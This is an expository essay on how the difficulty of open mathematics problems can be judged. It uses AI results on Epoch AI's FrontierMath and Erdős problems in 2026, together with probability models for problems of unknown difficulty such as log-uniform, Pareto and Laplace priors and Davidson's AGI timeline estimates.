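Epoch AI's other collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, sorts problems into four grades, which Epoch AI's *FAQ* defines by who would care about a solution. A problem is "moderately interesting" if it is at least ten years old, two independent teams have worked on it, and it connects to broader questions. A strong researcher would be happy to produce a "solid result" as typical work. A "major advance" would get the attention of most people in a whole area, such as number theory, and a "breakthrough" would interest most mathematicians in any area.

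According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement of January 2026, the mathematicians who contributed problems also estimated how hard each one was. They guessed how many people had seriously tried to solve it, with answers from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the most suitable mathematician in the world, working full time, would need for a 50% chance of solving it, with answers from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

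That is an absolute estimate with a stated solver and resource, which is rare for open problems. The contributors generally stressed that the estimated times were quite possibly "no better than noise", though Epoch AI thinks that such a wide range must contain some information.

*HorizonMath* (2026) is a similar collection of 113 mostly unsolved problems in eight fields. Some require an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal, and a formula passes the automated check if it matches enough digits. A match is strong evidence but not a proof, so a success on *HorizonMath* doesn't always mean the problem is solved.

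### Which rated problems fell

FrontierMath: Open Problems contained 15 problems in April 2026, according to the blogger extrasmall0 in *Moderately Interesting*. Epoch AI expanded it to 50 at the end of July. The table shows how many problems each tier had in April and some of the solutions from March onwards.

| Rating | Problems in April 2026 | Solutions include |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 4 | Ramsey-style hypergraph problem (March); elliptic curve of rank 30, added in the expansion (20 August) |
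| Solid result | 5 | Absolute Galois group of the 2-adic numbers (June) |
| Major advance | 3 | Polynomial for the group M23 (August) |
| Breakthrough | 3 | None in Epoch AI's change log up to 16 September |

AI had solved three problems by 31 July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In August, Epoch AI also marked a problem about Hadamard matrices as solved. These matrices are square grids of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places.

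The three solved problems in the table that were already in the set in April were solved in the order of their ratings. That is encouraging, but it would happen by chance one time in six. Two other problems don't fit this pattern. The elliptic curve problem had the lowest rating and was solved after M23, although it had been in the set for only about three weeks. Epoch AI's *Littlewood Polynomials with Large Normalized Mahler Measure* describes another problem rated moderately interesting, which was still open in August.

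The M23 problem shows both the uses and the limits of the time estimates. Every polynomial has a group of symmetries among its solutions, and mathematicians have long wondered whether every finite group arises in this way. Twenty-six exceptional finite groups are called sporadic. Huang, Jackson and colleagues explain in *The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q* that researchers settled the question for 25 of them between 1984 and 1989. The last one, M23, stayed open for another 37 years.

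Extrapolating from progress in the 1980s would have suggested a solution for M23 by about 1990, but the decades without one might have made the problem seem nearly impossible. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* estimated that solving it would take an expert 3–12 months and that only 5–10 people had made a serious attempt. The time estimate could be right despite the long wait if no expert had spent that long on the most promising approach.

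Six mathematicians using AI found the solution, and one of them thought it practically impossible to sharply separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI first credited the humans, and in September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems on which AI was instrumental but didn't work alone. The effort such a team spends on a problem is therefore not a reliable measure of how hard it is for humans alone or for AI alone.

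Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of ℚ₂* describes a problem that seems to have been hard mostly because it was tedious. Mathematicians had an explicit description of a certain infinite group for every prime number except 2. The question about 2 dated from 1982, and David Roe, who submitted it, expected the main obstacle to be a messy answer. Claude Fable 5 found an answer that passed the computer check on 9 June, and Roe and David Turturean later published a full proof.

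### Why an unsolved problem may not be hard

Epoch AI's tiers measure how many people would want to know the answer to a problem, so they are only a rough guide to its difficulty, as Erdős's prizes are.

Some of the problems may also have no solution of the kind requested. Epoch AI estimates that the share is very likely over 10% and probably under 40%. One problem amounts to disproving a conjecture about four-dimensional shapes, which is impossible if the conjecture is true. If the higher tiers contain more such problems, those tiers will look harder for AI than they are.

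The computer checks can also be unreliable. In July Epoch AI removed a breakthrough-rated problem that asked for a method to decide whether a knot can be untied by letting it pass through itself once. It had concluded that its program wouldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough, so a failed check would have been very weak evidence that a solution was wrong.

Records can be an especially misleading guide to difficulty. The rank of an elliptic curve, a curve given by a certain type of cubic equation, measures how many independent points with fractional coordinates it has. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* notes that the record of 29, set in 2024, was the first improvement in eighteen years. A team using an internal Anthropic model posted a curve of rank at least 30 on 20 August 2026, and one of rank at least 31 three days later.

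The Hadamard problem was to find such a grid with 668 rows, the smallest size for which none was known. Mathematicians had settled the two previous smallest open cases in 1985 and 2005, so a naive extrapolation would have given 2025. That forecast would have been very accurate, but it rests on a single gap of twenty years. The solution came from what Levent Alpöge of Anthropic called "weekend fun" with two friends and Claude, in a post quoted in *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026).

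### A problem that lost its rating

The Ramsey-style problem is the clearest case of experts changing a problem's rating after AI solved it. The task was to build hypergraphs (sets of points together with chosen groups of those points) that avoid a certain pattern and are larger than the best known ones by a constant factor.

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a Ramsey-style problem on hypergraphs in March 2026. According to Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, Will Brian, who had contributed the problem, called the solution exciting and planned to publish it. He had wondered about the same approach, but it had "seemed hard to work out". Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced that AI had solved one moderately interesting problem.

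On 31 July Epoch AI removed the problem from the collection, saying that it did not meet the minimum standard of notability "regardless of the content of the AI solution". Epoch AI explains in the *FAQ* for the expanded collection that it rated doubtful cases cautiously because it would be disappointing to downgrade a problem after somebody had solved it.

Epoch AI may well have been right about the problem. It was turning a pilot into a larger benchmark, and it was sensible to want a stricter minimum. But if people re-examine problems mainly after AI has solved them, and then lower some of the ratings, the resulting ratings will seem to predict what AI can do even if the original ones were worthless. To score the original rating fairly, the table above leaves it as it was in January.

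The problem's difficulty for AI was also changing quickly. When Epoch AI gave other models four attempts each, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 failed every time. The slightly newer Opus 4.6 succeeded once, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each succeeded twice. In January Epoch AI had tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on its open problems and reported that they didn't show much promise. The report was fair about those models, but it was out of date within about two months.

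### Success rates

AI companies usually announce the problems their models solve but not the ones they fail to solve. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems where nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

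For a few trials, we know how many problems the AI attempted. In January 2026 Terence Tao estimated that AI tools succeed on one or two per cent of Erdős problems, mostly the easier ones. The trial by Feng and colleagues fits that estimate. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the spring Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had by then translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The October figures come from Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* and Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*.

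| Date (2026) | Problems attempted | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | 700 Erdős problems listed as open | 13, of which 8 already had published solutions | 1.9% |
| Spring | 353 Erdős statements in Lean | 9 | 2.5% |
| September | 68 conjectures chosen by Bloom | 2 (GPT-6 Astra) | 3% |
| October | About 4,000 problems given to an unreleased OpenAI model | 372, including partial progress | 9% |

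Many of the problems in the early trials were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. Bloom tried to leave such problems out of his list, so the first three rows don't show a year of slow progress. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he estimates that AI had solved only about three to five Erdős problems of the standard of his list by August.

Two successes out of 68 are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%.

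The results of the other four models that Epoch AI tested are better evidence about Bloom's judgment. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 made a total of 272 attempts at problems on the list, and none succeeded. At the 2.5% rate of the spring trial, about seven attempts would have succeeded. The problems Bloom considered hard therefore seem to have been harder for AI than the average Erdős problem.

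Some of that difference may have arisen because the remaining problems were harder. AI systems and people had been working through Bloom's database all year and had solved the easiest problems by August, so even a random selection from the remaining 652 would have been harder than one from the previous winter. The budgets and methods differed too. Measuring how much Bloom's judgment added would require giving the same models the same $300 each for 68 problems that he had left out.

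The October figure comes from a much larger and more varied set of problems, mostly with a single prompt per problem. It includes partial progress, which doesn't count on the Lean benchmarks. It shows that a strong model can make some progress on roughly one in eleven problems of the kind OpenAI chose. It doesn't show whether the easier ones were solved first, since nobody had rated all 4,000 for difficulty in advance.

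First Proof, a project by a group of leading mathematicians, avoided several of these issues by using questions that its contributors had already solved but not published. Every problem therefore had a solution, and somebody knew how hard it had been to find. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*, credited OpenAI with solving half of the first set in February. In a later round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten new problems and had thirty expert referees judge the answers. At least one system got a passing grade on seven of the ten.

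Both sets consist of research problems, but the results differed widely, at 70% and 3%. The main difference between the sets is that a mathematician had already solved each First Proof problem in the course of ordinary work, while many people had tried and failed for decades to solve most of Bloom's. A long record of serious but failed attempts is evidence that a problem is difficult for AI as well as for people.

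### What the same problem costs an AI system

After the official run, Epoch AI let GPT-6 Astra try Bloom's problems again with larger budgets. These attempts gave mathematicians a rare direct measurement of how large a budget a particular solver needs for a particular open problem.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
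| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 56 conjectures remained unsolved after two to five completed attempts each, 172 attempts in all. The total cost was over $220,000. Every problem on the list seemed hard to Bloom, but some were solved on every attempt, each time for about the price of a good dinner or a cheap flight, while most weren't solved on any. The list gave every problem the same grade, so it didn't indicate which ones would be solved.

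The figures also show the limits of the threshold model, in which a problem is solved exactly when the resources reach a fixed amount. The same AI model solved Problem 74 six times, and the most expensive solution cost almost six times as much as the cheapest. A better description would give each problem a probability of being solved at each level of spending.

Problem 1 had the strongest evidence of being hard. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which different selections always have different totals. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, and the largest is half of 2^n. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number is about 0.22 times 2^n. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can't be smaller than some fixed fraction of 2^n. The question dates from 1931, when he was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem".

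Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n when n is large enough. It first did so during the official run, for $405. Epoch AI didn't count this success because it exceeded the $300 budget. Attempts had been able to run to about $550 because Epoch AI metered Astra's work at an older model's prices. With the larger budget, Astra's score would have been 3 out of 68.

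In Problem 74, too, the mathematicians who asked the question had expected the opposite answer. They suspected that a certain kind of infinite network exists, and Astra proved that it doesn't. An OpenAI model also disproved the unit distance conjecture, the most celebrated Erdős problem that AI had solved by that summer. Erdős conjectured that among n points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart always grows more slowly than n^(1+c), for every positive c, however small. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed c.

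This pattern may explain part of the difference between humans and AI. People who believe a conjecture tend to spend their time trying to prove it, which is impossible if it is false. A high difficulty estimate may then reflect the impossibility of a proof rather than how hard the conjecture is to disprove. An AI system can try both to prove and to disprove a conjecture with little effort, and either result counts as a success on FrontierMath Erdős.

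AI systems can also use results from more fields than any one person knows. The unit distance counterexample relied on class field theory, a deep part of number theory that experts on arrangements of points rarely used. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Bloom says mathematics has grown very unevenly because its researchers are so specialised, leaving many gaps between the areas they have developed. He thinks AI has been good at filling those gaps, but considers it an open question whether AI can invent new techniques. If he is right about the gaps, a problem between two fields could be hard for people but fairly easy for AI, while one that needs a new theory could be hard for both.

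These two kinds of problem are difficult to tell apart while they are open. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) states that nobody can know which of its problems need new theory before studying their solutions. Bloom adds that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty, and have often discovered the error through a surprisingly simple proof.

The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once people call it hard, so its reputation is partly why it stays open. He expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

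Something similar seems to happen between AI systems. One of OpenAI's ten August results was a proof that nonsofic groups exist. These are infinite groups that no sequence of finite structures can approximate well. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, relays a report that two older models then proved the same result in an ordinary chat window. They could perhaps have done so weeks earlier if someone had prompted them to.

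A benchmark's rules can also make a problem harder than its rating suggests. FrontierMath Erdős requires a model to write its proof in Lean, which can be harder than finding the idea. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a known theorem from scratch. A mathematician rating the problem's difficulty would rightly have ignored that work, since a person writing the proof can cite the theorem.

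### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

The Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems, worth $1 million each, have been the best-known ranking of open problems since 2000. One is whether a smooth flow under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water move, can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

Experts had useful evidence about this problem. In 2014 Tao constructed a modified version of the equations that conserves energy in the same way as the real ones and blows up. Any proof that the real equations never blow up would have had to use finer details of how fluids behave. The result also made blowup look more plausible. In June 2025 El País reported that Javier Gómez-Serrano and Google DeepMind hoped to settle the full problem soon. That September, a group including Gómez-Serrano and Tristan Buckmaster, working with DeepMind,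 used neural networks to find new kinds of blowup in simpler fluid equations.

OpenAI published a solution on 8 September 2026 showing that blowup can happen. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which is roughly a hundred years of work for a single agent. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the hundred agent-years leave out some of the most valuable effort.

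The people who hoped for an early solution were therefore roughly right about the date. They were following measurable progress towards a specific kind of answer, which is much better evidence of when a problem will be solved than its age or fame.

The official statement of the prize problem allows a blowup with or without a smooth outside force pushing the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses a force. Finding a blowup without one is at least as hard, because zero is one of the permitted forces. Mathematicians could therefore have ranked the two versions with certainty before anyone had solved either. Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of the unforced version on 20 November, ten weeks after the forced one.

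There was much less evidence for judging the difficulty of the Riemann hypothesis. Proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, it states that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. A proof would reveal a great deal about how prime numbers are spread out. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* reported that most serious mathematicians would never try to make progress on it because they considered it a waste of time. The article was about an Anthropic team's attempt to use Claude on the problem.

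In 1974 Norman Levinson proved that at least a third of the zeros lie on the line, and by 2020 other mathematicians had raised this to five twelfths. At that rate of one twelfth in 46 years, reaching 100% would have taken another 322 years, and even a share of 100% allows a few exceptions. The AI-assisted proof came in November 2026, six years after the five-twelfths result.

### Forecasts about AI in mathematics

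Some experts forecast what AI would be able to do instead of rating the difficulty of particular problems. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, that by 2030 AI would not be able to produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 on its own and at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt gave odds of three to one, which makes sense only if he thought his chance of losing was below 25%. In February 2026 he wrote that he expected to lose.

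For the July 2026 launch of the expanded FrontierMath: Open Problems, Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, predicted that AI would prove at least one "genuinely dramatic" new result within a year. AI did so in less than two months. Romik also expected that, for at least the next year, any AI breakthroughs would have fairly short proofs and mostly consist of counterexamples and rare mathematical objects.

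The Navier–Stokes result fits the second half of that prediction, since a flow that blows up is a rare object. The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP don't fit, because both state that no object of a certain kind exists. Romik had given the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a conjecture that Epoch AI's benchmark could include only if it were false.

Such forecasts depended heavily on the choice of question. In April 2026, traders in the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on the hardest math problems* gave a 51% chance that AI would solve a breakthrough-rated problem from Epoch AI's collection by the end of 2027. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not settle that question, though the traders would probably have called it a breakthrough.

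Litt expected a burst of solutions to "easy" problems, and perhaps some less easy ones, followed by a lull. Bloom expected batches of solutions with each new model and long quiet periods between them. Both forecasts concern order as much as dates, and the order has held up moderately well. In January AI was solving neglected Erdős problems. It resolved the unit distance conjecture in May, and in July Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known 1939 claim about polynomials. Navier–Stokes followed in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November.

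Someone who ranked these problems by reputation in January would have got the order of their solutions nearly right, but would probably have expected decades between the first and the last. All were solved within eleven months. The order also had exceptions. At the start of September, a week before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, Epoch AI reported that 63 of Bloom's 68 conjectures remained unsolved after all of Astra's attempts, and most of these are much less famous than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI had put about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, while Epoch AI's attempts with Astra cost an average of roughly $3,200 per conjecture, so some problems were probably solved earlier because they were famous.

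I think the predicted dates were wrong mainly because people misjudged how fast AI models would improve. Problem 74 was as hard in September 2026 as in the spring. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to solve it at a cost of $300, and the next model solved it in every attempt.

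## Assigning probabilities when difficulty is unknown

Nobody could have predicted from Bloom's list that Astra would solve one conjecture for as little as $47, while most of the others would remain unsolved after attempts costing thousands of dollars. But anyone who pays for such attempts has to set a budget, and any budget reflects a view of how likely the problem is to be cheap or expensive to solve.

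In the Global Priorities Project's 2014 post on problems of unknown difficulty, Owen Cotton-Barratt asked what probabilities someone should assign to possible values of a problem's threshold, D, when they know almost nothing about it. He roughly defined such ignorance as giving no tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 expert-years, more than a 30% probability.

### The same chance for every doubling

Suppose a funder can't say whether a problem needs ten expert-years or ten million. The funder has no more reason to expect a difficulty between 10 and 20 expert-years than one between 10,000 and 20,000, so it seems fair to give both ranges the same probability. Statisticians call this starting belief a log-uniform prior. Cotton-Barratt offers it as a rough substitute for a smoother curve with a hump in the middle.

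The chance of success then follows in a few steps:

1. Let x be the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest. On a logarithmic scale, the range between them has length ln(y/x).
2. Before anyone starts, the chance that D is no more than z is the share of the range that lies below z, which is ln(z/x)/ln(y/x).
3. Suppose people spend z without success. D must then be above z, and the part of the range that remains has length ln(y/z).
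4. Raising the total from z to z′ covers a length of ln(z′/z).
5. So the chance of success by the time the total reaches z′ is ln(z′/z)/ln(y/z).

The formula no longer includes the lowest plausible difficulty, because failure has ruled out everything below z. The funder still has to choose y.

For example, suppose the problem might need up to a million times the effort people have already spent on it. A million is about 2^20, so roughly 20 doublings remain, and the next one has a 5% chance of success. If people have worked on the problem at a constant rate for 70 years, one more year adds a seventieth to the total effort, and its chance of success is ln(71/70)/ln(1,000,000), or about 0.1%. But if total effort quadruples next year, that year covers two doublings and has a 10% chance.

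| How effort grows | Chance of success next year | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Same effort every year, after 70 years | 0.1% | About 70,000 years |
| Total grows by 4% a year | 0.3% | 176 years |
| Total doubles every year | 5% | 10 years |
| Total quadruples every year | 10% | 5 years |

All four rows describe the same problem and the same ignorance about it. In each, the chance reaches 50% when the total is a thousand times what it is now, and the rows differ only in how soon that happens.

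Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, points out that if effort grows by a fixed percentage each year, the solution is equally likely, as seen from today, to come in any year until total effort reaches y. If effort is constant, the chance falls each year, because each year's effort adds a smaller share to the total.

### The Pareto model

A log-uniform prior needs an upper limit, since without one the probabilities would not add up to 100%. Benja Fallenstein, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Alex Mennen, a student at Berkeley, avoided the limit by using a Pareto distribution in a paper on AGI, announced in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013). In this distribution, the chance of failure shrinks by the same factor with every doubling of effort but never reaches zero. If people have spent z effort without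 success, the chance that they will still have failed when the total reaches z′ is (z/z′)^α, where α controls how quickly that chance falls. For a doubling, z/z′ is 1/2, so the chance of success during the next doubling is 1 − 2^(−α).

| Assumption | Next doubling | Next year, after 70 years of constant effort | A year in which the total quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, y = 1,000 times z | 10% | 0.2% | 20% |
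| Log-uniform, y = a million times z | 5% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Log-uniform, y = a trillion times z | 2.5% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Pareto, α = 0.1 | 7% | 0.14% | 13% |
| Pareto, α = 0.5 | 29% | 0.7% | 50% |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 50% | 1.4% | 75% |

Raising the upper limit from a million to a trillion times z only halves the chances, because the formula uses the logarithm of y. Cotton-Barratt applied this approach to nuclear fusion. He assumed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1 trillion from a solution, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reached 100 times the amount spent so far. The expected benefit was about $22 per extra dollar. If a 50% chance required 10,000 times the amount spent so far, the benefit would still be about $11.

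The Pareto results depend heavily on α, which is hard to choose. Cotton-Barratt thinks people may find it easier to judge a plausible upper limit, which they can picture.

Repeated failure also affects the two models' predictions differently. After ten more failed doublings in the million-fold example, only about ten remain, so the chance of success in the next one rises from 5% to 10% in the log-uniform model. In the Pareto model, the chance per doubling never changes. The rising chance makes sense if y comes from a method that is sure to work. If y was only a guess, it might make more sense to raise y after ten failures than to raise the chance of success.

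A Pareto distribution puts a lot of probability on early success. If people have worked at a constant rate for 50 years and α is 1, the median wait is another 50 years, but the chance of success within the next ten is 17%. A normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 15 years would make that chance less than 1%. Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that people should emphasize short-term strategies much more than a normal distribution would suggest.

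However, as MIRI explains, they used the model to predict when people would get a clear idea of how much progress was still needed, rather than when AGI would arrive. They compared that point to an aircraft starting to taxi to the runway. This avoids an awkward feature of the Pareto model, which gives a problem some chance of being solved in the next minute even when everyone can see that it won't be.

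### Problems that may be impossible

A reader of the Global Priorities Project post asked how long people should expect to practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it worked. Cotton-Barratt replied that the model assumes the task is possible. For tasks that might be impossible, he suggested estimating the chance that the task is possible and multiplying the model's probability of success by that chance.

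In the million-fold example, a 20% chance that the problem is impossible reduces the next doubling's chance of success from 5% to 4%. Continued failure gradually makes impossibility more likely. If total effort grows a thousandfold without success, that rules out half of the 80% originally assigned to the problem being possible. The remaining 40% for possible but harder compares with 20% for impossible, so the chance that the problem is impossible has risen to one in three.

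### Objections to the starting belief

The usual objection to these models is that the modeller turns ignorance into a forecast by choosing a convenient scale. Giving every *amount* of effort up to a million times z the same probability seems just as neutral, but the chance of solving the problem during the next doubling of effort would then be about one in a million instead of one in twenty.

A fairly good reply to this is that spreading probability evenly over amounts puts 90% of it between y/10 and y, so a person who does that claims to know the order of magnitude of the difficulty quite well. By Cotton-Barratt's definition, they are not ignorant of it. But the reply justifies the logarithmic scale only for people who have no idea of the order of magnitude, and a specialist may have some idea.

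The choice of resource is harder to defend. If an AI laboratory doubles its total computation every year, a log-uniform prior over computation gives a 5% chance of success next year in the million-fold example. If people have already worked on the problem for 70 years, the same prior over years of work gives 0.1%. Whether the problem needs computation or time can't be determined mathematically, so a forecaster who picks one is making a substantial claim about how people solve problems.

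Known bounds should also change the curve. If a project requires 1,000 units of routine work, its total difficulty can't be below 1,000 and may well be only slightly above it. If a slow but certain method takes 100,000 units, the probability should spike at 100,000, since people can always fall back on that method.

A forecaster who can see enough of what is missing from a solution should move probability away from the near future. Cotton-Barratt accepts, for example, that spending another $100 on fusion today has practically no chance of solving it today, because physicists can see enough of the remaining obstacles. Steady progress towards a measurable goal can justify a narrower range around some later date, but the record of matrix multiplication is a reason not to make it very narrow.

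### Laplace's rule of succession

A much older rule uses repeated attempts instead of a threshold. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before any observations, every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It follows that after N sunrises and no failures, the probability of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

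By the same reasoning, after N years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + 2). Tom Davidson of the funder Open Philanthropy applied this rule to AGI in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He defined AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research began as a field in 1956, so there had been 64 years of failure by the end of 2020. The rule therefore gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

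Davidson then argued against using the rule in this way. The rule implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Anyone who knew that ambitious research usually takes a long time would have rejected those figures. The result also depends on the unit of time. Counting in months instead of years raises the chance of success within ten years to 99%.

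### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson kept the idea of repeated attempts but replaced the 50% starting chance with a lower one based on other technologies and research problems. If the chance of success in the first year is 1 in 300, the yearly chance falls to 1 in 364 after 64 years without success, and the chance of success in the next 16 years is 16/379, or about 4%.

The starting chance influenced the result more than anything else. Davidson thought the most relevant reference class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successful examples, with a median completion time of 75 years, and made some allowance for having chosen only successes. He also considered how often technology has transformed work and society, and how long mathematical conjectures stay open. He settled on a starting chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in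 100, and called all the arguments for this range fairly weak.

Counting each calendar year as one attempt gives a year with ten researchers the same weight as a year with ten thousand, so he also ran the calculation counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years as an attempt, and then each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system.

| What counts as an attempt | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
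|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The central estimate nearly quadruples from the first row to the last, mostly because Davidson expected computation to grow very fast. He also tried a log-uniform prior over computation, with limits taken from estimates of how much brains and evolution had used. This prior gave 15% if the most expensive training run by 2036 cost $100 million, and 29% if it cost $100 billion.

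Overall, Davidson gave AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036 (with a range from 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance of arriving by 2100. The central figures account for a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible.

Davidson deliberately excluded AI systems' abilities and rate of improvement from these estimates. He meant them as a starting point for someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly updates on the number of researchers, the amount of computation, and the continued failure to build AGI. When he added the assumption that AGI would not arrive by 2025, the 8% fell to 4.6%. But someone who made that adjustment today and ignored what AI systems have learned to do since 2020 would leave out most of the evidence.

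Davidson's calculations help to test the common argument that AGI must be far away because people have tried for decades and failed. A starting chance of 1 in 1,000 falls only to 1 in 1,064 after 64 failures. So anyone who thought in 2020 that AGI had a 1% chance of arriving by 2036 must have based nearly all of that pessimism on something other than those failures, such as a belief that the problem had looked extremely hard from the beginning.

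A forecaster can reach very low probabilities by assuming that AGI still needs several separate breakthroughs, as the Effective Altruism Forum post with six unsolved problems does. Under Laplace's rule, one missing piece gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, two give 4% and three give 0.8%, because every piece must be solved by then. This calculation assumes that the pieces are completely independent. Even if researchers had quickly solved 997 pieces out of 1,000, it would treat the last three as no easier than before. When Davidson assumed that AGI needed many pieces, without fixing how many were still missing, his estimates changed by less than a factor of two.

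### How long conjectures stay open

Another reader of Cotton-Barratt's post asked whether the difficulty of any set of solved problems had ever followed a Pareto distribution. Records of mathematical conjectures give a partial answer.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, which the research group AI Impacts compiled in 2014 and updated in 2020. The group recorded when mathematicians had posed and settled each conjecture, then estimated the share still open at each age, using a method that accounts for conjectures that remain open. The share falls exponentially, halving about every 117 years, so a conjecture has roughly a 0.6% chance of being settled in any given year, whether it is 50 years old or 300.

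A Pareto distribution over *calendar years* would look different. With α = 1, the yearly chance of a solution would fall from about 2% after 50 years to 0.3% after 300. But a Pareto distribution over *effort* fits the data well if effort grows by a steady percentage each year. For example, if the total effort spent on a typical conjecture grew by 4% a year, an α of about 0.15 would produce this half-life, and each doubling of effort would have a 10% chance of success. Nobody has measured how fast that effort grows, so we can't determine α from the data.

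A log-uniform prior with steadily growing effort fits less well. It implies that the share of open conjectures falls linearly to zero, so if half were settled after 117 years, none would be left after 234. However, the data include few very old conjectures, so the poor fit is only weak evidence against this model.

As Bergal warns, Wikipedia's list is also a biased sample. A conjecture proved within a week rarely becomes famous, and people may better remember old conjectures that were eventually settled.

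The data also end in 2020, before the summer of 2025, which Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes as a turning point in what AI could do. At 0.6% a year, mathematicians would need about twelve years to settle five of Bloom's 68 conjectures. GPT-6 Astra settled five within weeks of Epoch AI's first attempts. A rate per calendar year can be accurate for centuries and then become badly wrong when the amount or kind of effort suddenly changes.

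Whole research fields provide another check. If the difficulties of a field's problems are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, each doubling of total effort should solve about the same number of problems, so exponentially growing effort should produce discoveries at a constant rate. Cotton-Barratt notes that Rescher reported this pattern in 1978 for first-rate scientific discoveries, and that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly despite exponentially growing resources. The pattern seems weaker in young fields, where one study found that results grow faster than the logarithm of effort.

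### Refusing to choose a single probability

Deutsch would reject all these figures, since he denies that such probabilities exist. A less drastic option is to use a range of probabilities. The theory of imprecise probability, which the statistician Peter Walley developed in a 1991 book, represents a person's belief as a set of probability distributions. A funder who thinks y could reasonably be anywhere from a thousand to a trillion times z would give the next doubling a chance of between 2.5% and 10%, and would not treat any figure in that range as the best one.

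Giving a range seems more honest than saying 5%, because its width shows how much the forecaster knows. An insurer with records of a million similar customers and a funder guessing about fusion might both say "5%", though the insurer knows far more.

But a range of probabilities can leave people without a decision. Suppose a solution at the next doubling would cost a company $50 million, and the company can prevent the loss by spending $3 million now. The expected loss is $1.25 million at 2.5% and $5 million at 10%, so the precaution is worth buying at 10% but not at 2.5%. The company could follow a cautious rule and choose the option whose worst expected result is least bad. It would then buy the precaution, but it would be acting as if the chance were 10%, and the rest of the range would not affect its decision.

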